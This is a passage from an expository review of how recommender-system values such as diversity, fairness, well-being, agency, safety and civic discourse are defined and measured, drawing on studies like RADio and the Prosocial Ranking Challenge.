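The choice of target matters because a distance score measures how far a slate is from the target, but not in which direction. In their 2020 paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues reverse the supply to get a target for the critical model. The 2024 paper also describes a simpler approach, which is to compare the slate with the unreversed supply and aim for a high score. In the example, a slate that excluded the minority by showing no opposing articles would then score 0.37, almost the same as the 0.39 for a slate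 that gave those articles 70% of the attention. Measured from the reversed target, the first slate scores 0.74 and the second 0.05.

In the tests on Microsoft News, a random selection diverged most on every measure, so it came closest to what the critical model seemed to require, but the researchers do not recommend it. The four neural systems scored similarly on most measures, so RADio did not separate them from one another much better than intra-list diversity had. RADio did separate them clearly from the random selection. The researchers could not calculate intra-list diversity for random slates, so nobody knows whether it would have done the same.

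Small decisions about a metric also changed the results. The average calibration score was around 0.6 when the researchers sorted articles into broad categories such as "news" and "sports", and around 0.8 when they used narrower ones such as "baseball". The recommendations were the same in both cases, so a company could report either score.

The weakest part is the data on opinions and people, which limits how well the formula can work. The software estimated representation by searching the text for politicians and parties, though an article can mention a party without expressing its view. For alternative voices, it counted a person as a minority voice if it could not link the name to a Wikipedia page. The authors call this "largely oversimplified", and it lacks face validity because a dentist quoted in a local story would count as a minority voice, while a well-known member of parliament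 from an ethnic minority would not.

A skewed supply is another problem, because if a newspaper hardly covers a party, a slate that also ignores the party will match the supply very well. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the slate with something external, such as other publishers' output or the distribution of parties in government. They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which an organisation adopts a metric as a formality, and of outsiders who learn to exploit the metric to promote their own content.

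### What researchers build in practice

*Diversifying for Democracy* (Møller Hartley and Petrucci, 2024) analysed 57 papers on diversity in news recommenders, published between 2011 and August 2024. Until about 2018, computer scientists mostly presented diversity as a way to keep readers from getting bored with similar content. Later papers connect it with democracy and the fear of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with.

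The measures have changed less than the reasons for using them. Most papers still measure the variety of topics, or of political viewpoints on a left-right scale. Møller Hartley and Petrucci conclude that liberal models of democracy dominate in practice, while participatory and deliberative models are less prominent. Few papers try to measure whether news connects citizens with each other or draws them into public discussion, possibly because these effects are harder to translate into code.

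The analysis is qualitative and doesn't count the papers for each model. The label "liberal" is also open to question, because a liberal recommender in Helberger's scheme follows the user's interests, whereas topic diversity often means going beyond them. But Vrijenhoek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for a different reason. They say most current recommenders are liberal "inadvertently", because they are built to match personal preferences.

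Møller Hartley and Petrucci also question whether diversity should be measured on a single website. Someone who reads about politics in one newspaper and sport in another may already get a varied mix of news, and pushing politics on them in the second newspaper might drive them away.

More recent work has started to use these measures to build recommenders as well as to evaluate them. *D-RDW* (2025) compares news recommenders against explicit target values, so the best score is the one closest to the target. Even for intra-list diversity, the target is below 1, because the mix of articles the researchers want isn't the most varied one possible.

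*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies RADio to candidate generation. It replaces politicians and parties with frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. Its "alternative voices" score compares the frames in the recommended articles with those in the user's reading history. The original score of the same name was about people from minority groups, so the two scores measure different things.

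### Fair to users or fair to creators

Fairness has the same problem of definition, and more people have a direct stake in how it is defined. Users want recommendations as good as everyone else's, while creators want a fair chance of being seen. Yan, Harvey and colleagues explain in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) that these aims can easily conflict.

A common way to measure fairness for users is to compare how accurate the recommendations are for different groups, such as women and men. The fairest result is a difference of 0. A platform can reach that by making recommendations more accurate for the worse-off group or less accurate for the other, so it makes sense to report each group's average accuracy along with the difference.

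On the creator side, the quantity to compare is exposure. A standard assumption is that attention falls with rank according to a formula such as

$$e(r) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

where $e(r)$ is the exposure of an item at rank $r$. The first four places then get 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. Suppose a slate has four songs, two by artists from group A and two from group B, with predicted relevance of 0.92 and 0.91 for A's songs and 0.90 and 0.89 for B's. Ranking by relevance puts A's songs in the top two places.

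A's average exposure is (1 + 0.63)/2, or about 0.82, and B's is (0.50 + 0.43)/2, or about 0.47. B's songs are only about 2% less relevant on average, but A's get 75% more exposure. A ranking turns tiny differences in score into large differences in position, so this can happen without anyone being prejudiced. If the system learns from the resulting plays, A's lead may grow.

The size of the gap depends on how steeply attention is assumed to fall with rank. With RADio's weights of $1/r$, the averages would be 0.75 for A and 0.29 for B, so A would get more than two and a half times as much exposure as B.

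Reordering helps, but it can't make this slate completely equal. The order A, B, B, A gives group A an average exposure of 0.72 and group B 0.57. The song at the top also still gets more than twice the exposure of the one at the bottom. That matters under individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar cases, whereas group fairness only compares averages. Alternating works better, because if B's songs take the top two places on every second visit, both groups average 0.64 over time.

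Listeners would hardly notice the change. If we weight each song's relevance by its exposure, the slate with B on top scores about 0.6% lower than the original. The loss is small because the songs are almost equally relevant. It would be larger if B's songs matched the listener poorly. The platform would then have to decide whether relevance justifies the difference in exposure, or whether its predictions of relevance are low because few people have had the chance to hear B's songs.

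Creators don't always want more exposure. Yan and colleagues cite research finding that a "debiased" system can expose creators to harassment by showing their work to people outside its intended audience. Other studies have found that users often prefer gender-biased recommendations even when they know about the bias. A platform that relied on user satisfaction alone would have little reason to correct that bias.

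### How practitioners choose

Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 machine-learning practitioners who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The practitioners struggled to define fairness for a recommender. Many existing metrics were designed for classification, such as deciding who gets a loan, where a good outcome is clear. A recommender must satisfy several groups, and its recommendations affect the data it later learns from.

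They also lacked time for fairness work, and the technical, legal, data and fairness teams had no common language for discussing it. The interviews took place over three weeks in 2022, so the companies' practices may have changed since. A study of 11 people can identify problems but can't show how common they are.

It does agree with earlier interviews by Jessie Smith and colleagues, some of them at a microlending platform, which found that competing stakeholder interests were a main difficulty in selecting a fairness metric. A team can't choose between equal accuracy for users and equal exposure for creators on technical grounds alone, and some group-fairness metrics can't be satisfied at the same time.

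Burke and colleagues propose that the affected groups check each metric by judging whether its results make sense and whether it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. They find that fairness metrics in the research literature have generally not come from such consultation. Practitioners in industry also have little freedom to consult widely, even when they think it would be valuable.

Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) write in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that evaluations of recommenders still rarely include measures of diversity and fairness, and that researchers tend to add fairness metrics after designing the system. They cite a review of papers from 2017 to 2022 that were specifically about evaluation. Almost a third of these used a single metric, and more than 70% used three or fewer, which leaves little room to measure fairness to users and creators as well as accuracy.

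According to research that Yan and colleagues cite, another reason some organisations avoid assessing fairness where the law does not require it is that evidence of unfairness could add to their legal liability.

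## Values that resist measurement

Once a team has chosen definitions of diversity and fairness, it can score both from its own records, such as which items the platform showed and to whom. For many other values on the 2022 list, the appendix gives a psychological scale or a national statistic that an engineer can't put into a ranking formula, for reasons that vary from value to value.

### Well-being happens mostly off the platform

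The appendix gives three scales for well-being. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate their agreement with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". On the Positive Affect and Negative Affect Scales, they report how interested, distressed, excited or upset they have felt over a period such as the past week. The third scale covers psychological functioning, including purpose in life and relationships with others. Stray (2020) notes in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* that even a single question about life satisfaction, answered from 0 to 10, is informative enough for evaluating government policy.

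The trouble is that a ranker needs a score for each post, and these scales give a score for a person's life. Suppose someone takes the same survey twice. The change in their score is roughly

$$W_2 - W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i + u$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two scores, $c_i$ is the contribution of post $i$, $n$ is the number of posts the person saw in between, and $u$ is the effect of everything else, such as work, sleep and family. The platform knows the left-hand side and has to find $n + 1$ unknowns. Even this is too simple, because contributions don't simply add up. One diet video may be harmless, while an endless stream of them could harm someone with an eating disorder.

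In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of American volunteers around the 2024 presidential election, and analysed 9,386 people who kept it installed for at least a week. Over six months they recorded 196 million items that participants saw, or about 21,000 per person, but each person filled in at most three full surveys.

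Random assignment solves part of the problem. If chance decides who gets a new ranking, other influences on people's lives average out between the groups, so researchers can estimate the effect of a whole ranking on a group, though not that of any single post. The experiment used the World Health Organization's five-item well-being index, on which people report how often in the past two weeks they have, for example, felt calm and relaxed. The average effect of the five rankings was −0.003 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread). The standard error was 0.019, so the true effect probably lies between about −0.04 and 0.03.

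This rules out a large average effect in either direction. For comparison, Stray and colleagues cite a longitudinal study that linked social media use with a fall in mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. But the experiment compared one ranking with another, and only on desktop computers, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites combined. Most social media use is on phones, where the extension did not work. The result therefore does not show whether ranking affects well-being at normal levels of use.

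An effect of 0.02 standard deviations might matter on a platform with a billion users, but it is expensive to detect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it would take about four times as many people. These researchers had already contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. A platform could run a far larger test on its own users, but it would still wait months for the results.

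Participants also reported whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them negatively or seemed bad for the world. An index of these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear worsening. Designers therefore face a choice between questions about the platform, whose answers change with the ranking, and questions about life, which are closer to what well-being means but whose answers hardly change.

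### From well-being to something a designer can build

Facebook got around the problem in 2018 by optimizing for "meaningful social interactions". In a diagram of that system, Stray marks the effects on well-being as unobserved because they happen outside people's use of Facebook. YouTube began using surveys of users' satisfaction with its recommendations around 2015, but satisfaction with recommendations is also different from well-being.

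An earlier decision at YouTube shows why the waiting time matters. A vice-president of engineering there recalled that the company stopped recommending lurid, tabloid-style videos. Watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then increased. A three-week test would have recorded the change as a loss. Slow effects on well-being would be at least as easy to miss, although watch time is not the same as well-being and this is the company's own account.

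Designers can also derive features from what people mean by well-being, without measuring it first. In *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms*, Figueroa, Marin and colleagues (2026) interviewed six experts and held a focus group with six users aged 18 to 25. They started from a review that distinguishes 24 conceptions of mental well-being. Because people rarely use these terms in conversation, the researchers looked for norms, which are concrete expectations of how a platform should behave, and worked from these towards design requirements.

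One norm for authenticity is that a platform should encourage people to share genuine content. Two possible requirements based on this norm are hiding the number of likes and removing filters that beautify faces. Focus group participants thought likes were harmless when people were celebrating something but harmful when they were seeking validation, and that removing filters altogether could take away some of the fun. A forced pop-up after five minutes of scrolling could also annoy people more than it helped them, so the researchers recommend reminders that users choose and adjust for themselves.

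This is more useful to a designer than a life-satisfaction scale, because a designer can build a reminder. The study's sample of twelve is too small to show whether such a reminder would make anyone happier. The participants, whom the study calls adolescents, had an average age of 24, so they were also older than the young people at the centre of the public argument.

A third proposal replaces well-being with long-term user value, which is easier to ask about. The term covers people's considered, forward-looking preferences, as opposed to what they click on in the moment. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms optimize for it, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) explains what would count as evidence of it. The best evidence comes from settings in which users state their preferences directly. If few people use these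 settings, a platform can look at which accounts users follow, survey a sample of users, or predict how the rest would have answered.

The proposal also includes an outside check. If many users regret their time on a platform or report a loss of self-control, the estimate of long-term value is probably wrong. Regret is a good choice because it concerns the platform specifically and people can report it soon afterwards. One of Figueroa and colleagues' participants described it as the feeling of having wasted the day by scrolling too much. Long-term user value is a better target than clicks, but it still measures what people want. People can have considered preferences that are bad for them, and a feed can make them feel worse without their suspecting that it is the cause.

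Engineers would also need a method for optimizing over months. Most recommenders are myopic, meaning they predict only the response to the next slate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards that depend on a whole sequence of choices. Stray and colleagues describe an educational recommender that used this method to help students learn faster and complete more courses. Education is a favourable case because progress can be measured through finished lessons and marked answers. For well-being, the system would need a measurement of each individual that is accurate and easy to collect, which the scales don't provide.

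### Agency and autonomy change with the system

The appendix gives two scales for agency. The General Self-Efficacy Scale has items such as "It is easy for me to stick to my aims and accomplish my goals". The Autonomy Scale, from a 1994 article in a family therapy journal, covers family loyalty, values, emotions and behaviour. Neither scale is about recommenders, and someone who is independent of their parents may still watch whatever video comes next.

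The appendix lists the survey statement "I feel in control of my news feed" under control. The statement is at least relevant to that value, but such impressions are unreliable, because placebo settings, even ones with random effects, can satisfy users. In one study that Stray and colleagues cite, people could control how varied their news was, but the variety they perceived didn't correlate with the variety they got. Users could therefore rate a fake setting higher than a working one in a survey.

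A team can test the slider itself by moving it and comparing the slates before and after. They have to check that the slate changed in the direction the user intended, not only how much it changed, because a random control would change it too. The intended direction can be hard to define. "Show less about football" clearly covers match reports, but Stray and colleagues ask whether it covers political protests by athletes. It's also unclear how much less the user wants, and whether the request is for this evening or for good.

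Counting how many people use a control isn't enough to tell whether users are satisfied. Most recommender controls never attract more than a few percent of users, and the rest may be content with the default, unaware of the settings, or convinced that the settings do nothing. A participant in Figueroa and colleagues' focus group had turned off notifications about a slight acquaintance's stories and kept getting them. If that person gives up on the settings, their records on the platform will look the same as a satisfied user's.

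Stray and colleagues suggest collecting feedback through things people already do, such as clicking LinkedIn's "Insightful" reaction or a proposed "respect" button. This would bring in many more responses, but people press such buttons partly to communicate with others. Someone may click "respect" on a friend's post out of politeness, so the click may be weak evidence of what they want in their feed.

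A user's control and agency sometimes conflict. Suppose a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research shows that diet videos make the disorder worse, and the user keeps asking for them. The platform respects the user's control over the feed if it supplies the videos. Withholding them might protect the user's ability to run their own life, or it might just overrule an adult. Self-efficacy scores from before and after the videos were withheld wouldn't show which, because the illness may affect the user's answers.

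There is a more general version of this problem. Let $x_t$ be the slate a user sees at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ the user's preferences at that time. Satisfaction depends on how well they match, but what people see can also change what they like:

$$s_t = m(x_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is satisfaction, $m$ measures the match, and $f$ describes how preferences develop. Engineers normally think of choosing $x_t$ to suit $\theta_t$, but over time a system can also raise $s_t$ by moving $\theta_t$ towards content it can easily supply. If a user goes from enjoying six recommendations out of ten to enjoying nine, the system may have learned the user's taste or narrowed it, and the score is the same in either case.

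The evidence that recommenders change users' preferences is mixed. Several simulations with different assumptions have produced a loop in which users choose certain items, the recommender narrows its output, and the users' preferences narrow in turn. These simulations show that the loop is possible, but they have to assume how preferences respond. Researchers have also used automated accounts to follow particular topics. These accounts generally get more of whatever they engage with, but bots have no preferences to change, so the experiments can't show whether recommenders persuade people. Among real Twitter users, the algorithmic timeline reduced consumption of more politically extreme material compared with a chronological feed.

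A changed preference isn't necessarily harmful. People come to like jazz by hearing it, for example. Stray and colleagues associate manipulation with unwanted changes, intended or not, but a person may object to a change in advance and be glad of it afterwards. A satisfaction survey records only the later opinion. Researchers could also ask people at the start what they hope to get from a service and compare their answers with what they choose a year later, but this wouldn't show which of the two opinions should count.

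### Safety and accuracy depend on disputed definitions

Hate speech is easier to observe than well-being because it appears in posts on the platform. However, Stray and colleagues note that its definition is under constant debate and that every choice of definition has some undesirable side effect.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, ten contain threats or slurs against an ethnic group, and 30 more contain demeaning generalizations or jokes about it. Under a narrow definition that covers only the first ten, 1% of the posts are hate speech. Under a broad definition that covers all 40, 4% are. A classifier that finds exactly the first ten catches 100% of hate speech by the narrow definition and 25% by the broad one. A platform can therefore reduce its hate speech figure, or improve its detection rate, by narrowing its definition. If it instead broadens the definition to include any use of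 a slur, it will remove posts by members of the group who are describing the abuse they get.

Human labels aren't neutral, because raters often disagree about these categories. A developer who trains and tests a model on the majority's answers may report high accuracy while consistently overruling some of the people affected. Context makes measurement harder still. In an example from Stray and colleagues, the caption "love the way you smell today" means one thing on a picture of a rose and another on a picture of a skunk. Models that include the structure of the surrounding network predict toxic conversations better, but their assessment of a post then depends partly on whom its author associates with.

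*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports several failures of this kind. Two of its rankings used classifiers from Google's Perspective API, a service that scores the tone of comments. The team dropped the score for nuance because it mostly reflected the length of a comment, so using it would have promoted long comments whether or not they were nuanced. It dropped the scores for profanity, sexual content and flirtation from the ranking meant to demote toxic posts because they flagged too many constructive ones. It also dropped the "severe toxicity" score because it was nearly identical to the one for ordinary toxicity.

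The appendix does not define hate speech. Its only indicator for safety is whether people think most others can be trusted, which is a standard survey question about society but an odd way to assess a platform. Someone harassed every day by a single stalker may still think most people are trustworthy, and a burglary may make a user wary even if they have never received an abusive message.

The ranking experiment included the question. Stray, Baker and colleagues report a 1.7-point rise in trust on a 100-point scale, clearest in the ranking that demoted toxic posts, as one would hope if the indicator reflected safety. But on the scale printed in the paper, 0 means that most people can be trusted and 100 means that you can't be too careful. Unless the researchers reversed the answers before analysing them, which the paper doesn't mention, a higher number means less trust. They may well have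 done so, but until this is clear the result shouldn't count for much.

Accuracy has a better indicator, which is how common misinformation is among recommended items and how much users engage with it, but someone still has to decide what is false. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, and a claim may spread widely before they reach it. Rating sources takes less work. One of the five rankings in the experiment added posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. These ratings cover everything an outlet publishes, including its mistakes, but don't cover a true story from an unknown account.

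Even a perfectly accurate feed may not make people better informed. In the same experiment, participants judged whether recent political headlines were true, some of which the researchers had altered. People whose feeds included the extra news scored 0.089 standard deviations lower than they would have without it (standard error 0.066), which is compatible with no effect. The quiz was a crude test of knowledge, with only about five headlines. Still, a platform that reported only the reliability of its sources would have shown an improvement even though quiz scores did not improve.

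### Civic discourse belongs to a society

Several entries on the 2022 list concern how people behave in public life. The appendix gives voter turnout, peaceful demonstrations, volunteering and donations as indicators of civic engagement, and measures of polarization as indicators of tolerance. Researchers also score the civility of posts. These measures can easily give conflicting results.

Affective polarization is usually measured with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards their own party and the other one from 0 to 100. The measure is the gap between the two ratings. In the ranking experiment the average gap was about 40 degrees, and the new rankings reduced it by about 1.5 degrees. The wider index, which also includes how comfortable people are with friends from each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers compare the change in the thermometer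 gap with the average rise in American polarization, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the new rankings reversed about two and a half years of that rise.

Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. If someone's rating of their own party falls from 75 to 73.5 and their rating of the other party stays at 35, the gap shrinks by 1.5 degrees, although they like their opponents no better. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other party, which are arguably closer to what people fear about polarization, did not change significantly. The effect on the index is also only modestly significant for a study with about ten main outcomes.

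Similar results elsewhere make this finding more credible. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model identified posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party. For one week, the researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants to show more or fewer of these posts. This shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by two degrees on a feeling thermometer.

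Polarization also has different causes in different places, so a platform can't use a national trend to measure its own effect. Stray and colleagues point out that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it hasn't risen in several countries with similar internet use. When researchers paid Americans to stay off social media for several weeks, polarization over issues fell slightly. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, a similar break increased a measure of ethnic polarization, perhaps because people had less contact with other groups.

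Voter turnout is a convenient measure because officials already count it. In one experiment, social media messages raised turnout by around 1%, which shows that a platform can have a detectable effect. But the messages directly encouraged people to vote, which is very different from changing how a feed ranks ordinary posts. Elections are also rare, and turnout can be high even when public discussion is terrible, since people may vote because they are terrified of the other side rather than because they understand the issues.

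Civility is the easiest of these to build into a ranking because it is a property of a post. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, 2026), a lecture on a ranking experiment by one of the researchers who ran it, discusses the reliance on toxicity scores as one of the difficulties of such research. In the experiment, a ranking that promoted compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts reduced the polarization index by 0.015 standard deviations, which could be chance. One that also demoted insults and outrage reduced it by 0.042, which probably wasn't chance. The difference between the two is too small to be statistically reliable, so we can't yet conclude that demotion caused the larger reduction. Civility also isn't enough to judge a post by, because a polite post can be false or trivial and an angry one can be about a real injustice.

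All three measures have a further limitation when researchers obtain them by changing some individuals' feeds. If a whole platform began to reward constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write differently, and users would see the difference even in posts whose ranking hadn't changed. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't detect this, because the people writing the posts still face the old incentives. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured, and they may be right, but their design can't test it.

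The law adds some urgency to these questions. Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommenders. It names four areas:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

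The Act defines "recommender system" but not "civic discourse". Stray and colleagues describe an earlier draft, which mentioned civic discourse in connection with manipulation of the service. The final text covers any actual or foreseeable negative effect, so a platform has to consider how its feed ordinarily works as well as campaigns by hostile outsiders.

Without a definition, a platform has considerable freedom to choose what to measure, and that choice could decide the outcome. The ranking that added news reduced polarization, had no clear effect on knowledge of the news, and worsened people's reported experience of the platforms. An assessor could call it good, neutral or possibly bad for civic discourse, and support each conclusion with a respectable survey. Stray and colleagues add that a regulator who settled on a metric would still have to set an acceptable level, and that no single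 set of metrics will suit every recommender.

Some apparently neutral measures give strange results. One proposed measure of how much a platform "amplifies" a type of content divides the content's share of what users see by its share of everything available. Suppose hostile posts are 2% of the available posts and 4% of what users see, so their amplification is 2. Then a network of fake accounts floods the platform, and hostile posts rise to 8% of the available posts and 10% of what users see. Amplification falls to 1.25, although users now see two and a half times as many hostile posts.

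### Progress, duty and tradition

Even before measurement, it's hard to say what a recommender would do differently if it respected the values in these entries. For progress, the appendix gives only a national statistic, the Human Development Index, and no example design. The missing design is a bigger gap than the lack of a good metric, because a team can test a proxy only if it has some idea how the system might affect the outcome. A service could recommend courses or jobs, but the list already has entries for personal growth and labor, and it's unclear what progress would add to them.

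The entry for duty lists a scale of personal control and responsibility as its indicator and a feature for charitable donations as its design. Donations are easy to count, but the appendix defines duty in contrast to self-interest, so the motive matters, and a payment record doesn't show it. Many duties also take people away from the platform. Someone who closes the app to look after a sick parent is doing what the entry describes, but the platform records only a short session.

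Tradition is the easiest of the three to calculate. Its indicator is the percentage of locally produced content, and its design is the promotion of cultural events. That percentage is precise but only loosely related to the value. A new quiz show filmed in the capital counts towards it, while a recording of old folk songs by emigrants does not. The appendix describes traditions as practices, symbols and beliefs that represent a group's shared experience, so a better measure would need members of the group to judge what represents them. Their judgements would resemble the human ratings used for productive diversity, and raters would disagree in the same way.

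These values are probably more useful as questions for a design review than as optimization targets. For example, a team that runs a music service in Wales can usefully discuss what it owes to Welsh-language music without having a way to score tradition.

### Whether an imperfect survey is better than none

One could object that platforms have to rank posts somehow, and that if they ignore well-being because the measurements are poor, they will rely on predicted engagement instead. On this view, a rough survey is better than nothing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute takes a similar position when it insists that evidence of long-term value must come from desires people have expressed, even if only some users express them.

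The ranking experiment allows a partial test. One of its rankings replaced some political posts with others that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. People who got this ranking performed about 0.6 more actions a day, such as likes and shares, on top of an average of just under six, but they also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.064 standard deviations. The survey therefore revealed a problem that engagement data alone would have missed, as predicted in the reply.

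The news ranking, by contrast, had the largest estimated reduction in polarization of the five, 0.044 standard deviations, and also the largest fall in reported experience, 0.068. A company that used the experience survey to choose among rankings would have rejected this one first. The survey was informative about experience, but using it as a stand-in for everything the company cares about would have worked against tolerance.

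Noise is a separate problem because it can make an ineffective ranking appear to improve well-being. If a company tried 20 new rankings, none of which affected well-being, and measured each as precisely as this experiment did, the best of the 20 would on average appear to raise well-being by about 0.035 standard deviations by chance alone. The company would adopt that ranking and announce an improvement that had not happened. If the ranking was also worse in some way that nobody measured, users would have been better off without the survey.

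More survey questions would help, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* explains that participants will answer only a limited number. The organisers placed short weekly surveys in people's feeds, but these showed no significant effects, possibly because too few people replied. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first full survey, 3,739 completed the last.

Surveys therefore work well for questions that are specific, recent and close to the product, such as whether people regret the past hour or learned anything useful. They work much less well for life satisfaction, where the signal is faint, and for civic discourse, which individual answers capture only in part. For those values, survey results are more useful as an occasional check on a ranking than as a metric to maximize.

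| Value | Main obstacle | Most usable indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Effects occur off the platform, over months | A well-being scale in a large randomized test; surveys of regret | The effect of single posts; harm that people don't connect with the platform |
| Agency, autonomy | The system may change the preferences it serves | Stated goals compared with later choices | Whether the earlier or later preference should count |
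| Control | Feeling in control differs from having it | A test of whether settings change the slate as users intend | People who never find or try the settings |
| Safety | People dispute what counts as harm | Prevalence of harmful posts under a published definition | Harm outside the definition; effects off the platform |
| Accuracy | Someone has to decide what is false | Prevalence of misinformation among recommended items | Claims nobody has checked; what people end up believing |
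| Civic discourse | The value belongs to a society | Affective polarization, reported separately for each side | How politicians, journalists and other authors adapt |
| Progress | No known design | None for a single platform; the Human Development Index covers countries | Any contribution by the recommender |
| Duty | Motives are invisible | Donations and volunteering | Obligations that people meet elsewhere |
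| Tradition | Origin is easier to count than meaning | Share of locally produced content | Whether the content matters to the group |

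## Values and people missing from the lists

Most of the evidence that the 2022 list has gaps comes from comparing it with other lists, rather than from critics or the compilers' own admissions.

### Criticism and admissions

The 2022 list seems to have drawn little published criticism, and later researchers have mostly adopted it. Burke and colleagues regrouped it for the music business. In *Project HERMES*, KInIT, a Slovak research institute, ran workshops on recommender design with a 31-value framework inspired by the list. The closest thing to an objection is Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' complaint that Alexandria, the library that absorbed the 2022 list, does not record which values conflict. That complaint is about structure and doesn't identify a missing value. The lack of criticism is only a weak endorsement, because a team that borrows a list as a starting point has little reason to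 look for what it lacks.

Both Stray and colleagues and Burke and colleagues admit that their lists are incomplete, but a designer can't work out what to add from that admission alone. Stray and colleagues are more specific about involving people. They acknowledge that they have "not provided a process for eliciting input from stakeholders" and that the methods they find promising, such as user juries, are not yet well developed for recommenders.

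### The list beside Schwartz's 19 values

Schwartz's circle is a useful comparison because it covers life in general. The table sorts Schwartz's 19 values by how well the 2022 list covers them, with the closest entries in brackets. A match is clear if an entry covers the main idea of a value, and partial if it covers only part of that idea.

| Schwartz's group | Clear match | Partial match | Absent |
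|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought (liberty); self-directed action (agency, autonomy); hedonism (entertainment, well-being) | Stimulation (knowledge) | – |
| Self-enhancement | – | Achievement (recognition, personal growth); face (recognition, self-expression) | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Personal security (safety); tradition (tradition, history) | Societal security (safety, tolerance); rule conformity (duty); interpersonal conformity (tolerance, safety) | Humility |
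| Self-transcendence | Caring (care, compassion); universal concern (fairness, equality); preservation of nature (environmental sustainability); tolerance (tolerance, constructive discourse) | Dependability (duty, care) | – |

The 2022 list covers one half of Schwartz's circle much better than the other. Seven of the nine values under openness to change and self-transcendence have a clear match, compared with two of the ten under self-enhancement and conservation. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, Schwartz's tolerance is acceptance of people different from oneself, while the 2022 entry is mainly about political groups, so a stricter reader might call that match partial. But several such changes would be needed to remove the imbalance.

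The BBC's "having stability" is also missing, which fits the pattern. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used "stability" as the plain name for the whole conservation group when they showed it to users. They recruited participants from across the political spectrum because values may vary with political orientation. If they do, a list with little about order and rules may suit some users less well than others. It is not known whether the compilers' own politics affected what they left out.

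### Which absences are faults

Neither control nor agency covers dominance, because dominance is power over other people. It makes sense that Stray and colleagues omitted it, since they were listing values that recommenders should support, and few designers would want to help people dominate each other.

It is less sensible if a platform turns the list into a set of controls. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders let someone who is tired of posts about status turn dominance down, but only because the system labels posts for dominance.

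A team with the 2022 list could instead promote the opposite of what it dislikes. The natural opposite of boasting is humility, but that is missing too. Leaving it out is defensible on practical grounds, since humility was among the values on which Epstein and colleagues' raters differed most, and ranking people's posts by modesty would be slightly absurd. But a designer can encourage humility without scoring posts, for example by hiding the number of likes, and a checklist ought to prompt such ideas.

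Wealth, which Schwartz includes under resources, is a more serious gap. The closest 2022 entry is labor, but it describes the harm that unemployment does "beyond the effects of income loss", not income itself. Burke and colleagues list the goals that different groups might have in music streaming. Monetary reward is a goal for songwriters and artists, record labels, the streaming service and concert venues, but not for listeners, whose goals are enjoyment, well-being and personal development. The 2022 list probably lacks an entry for income because it mostly describes values from the user's side.

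The entry on fairness doesn't fill this gap. In an example with invented figures, a service gives 1,000 artists equal exposure, and each artist gets 10,000 plays a month at 0.3 cents per play. The service scores perfectly on fairness of exposure, but each artist earns only $30 a month.

Achievement is a less serious omission. Schwartz defines it as success by social standards, such as a promotion. The 2022 entries on recognition and personal growth concern approval from others and reaching one's potential, which are not quite the same, but a designer who worked from them would be unlikely to miss much.

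The 2022 list covers rule conformity, meaning compliance with rules and laws, only through duty. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognize a risk that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to force values on people. A setting that promotes obedience would be especially useful for that, which is a good reason not to cover rule conformity more fully.

Interpersonal conformity means avoiding upsetting or harming others, and the 2022 list covers much of this through civil conversation and protection from bullying. It may also be a poor basis for ranking a feed. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people which of two feeds was ranked by interpersonal conformity, they chose correctly in 47.1% of trials, about the same as guessing. They chose correctly in every trial for preservation of nature. These figures are rough because the experiment averaged only about 30 trials per value.

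### Values that users name

Thirty international students from 16 countries at Israeli universities took part in six focus groups in June 2022. They discussed the Like, Comment and Share buttons on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Each participant received cards with the names and short definitions of 32 values, then chose three that each button promotes and three that it hinders. Overall, they agreed that the buttons promote expression, care and community, and hinder privacy, mindfulness, peace and safety.

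Of these seven values, only mindfulness and peace have no entry of their own on the 2022 list, though it covers part of each. The designs for mental health include reminders to take a break, which might help with mindfulness, and the entries on tolerance and safety deal with hostility. But a feed full of polite political arguments could do well on constructive discourse without giving someone any peace.

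Participants said the Like button hinders humility, because it is hard to stay humble when other people's approval is counted in public. They said the Share button hinders choice, because friends and relatives who share something expect them to look at it. The 2022 entries on control and agency concern what a platform does to its users, so they don't address this pressure between users.

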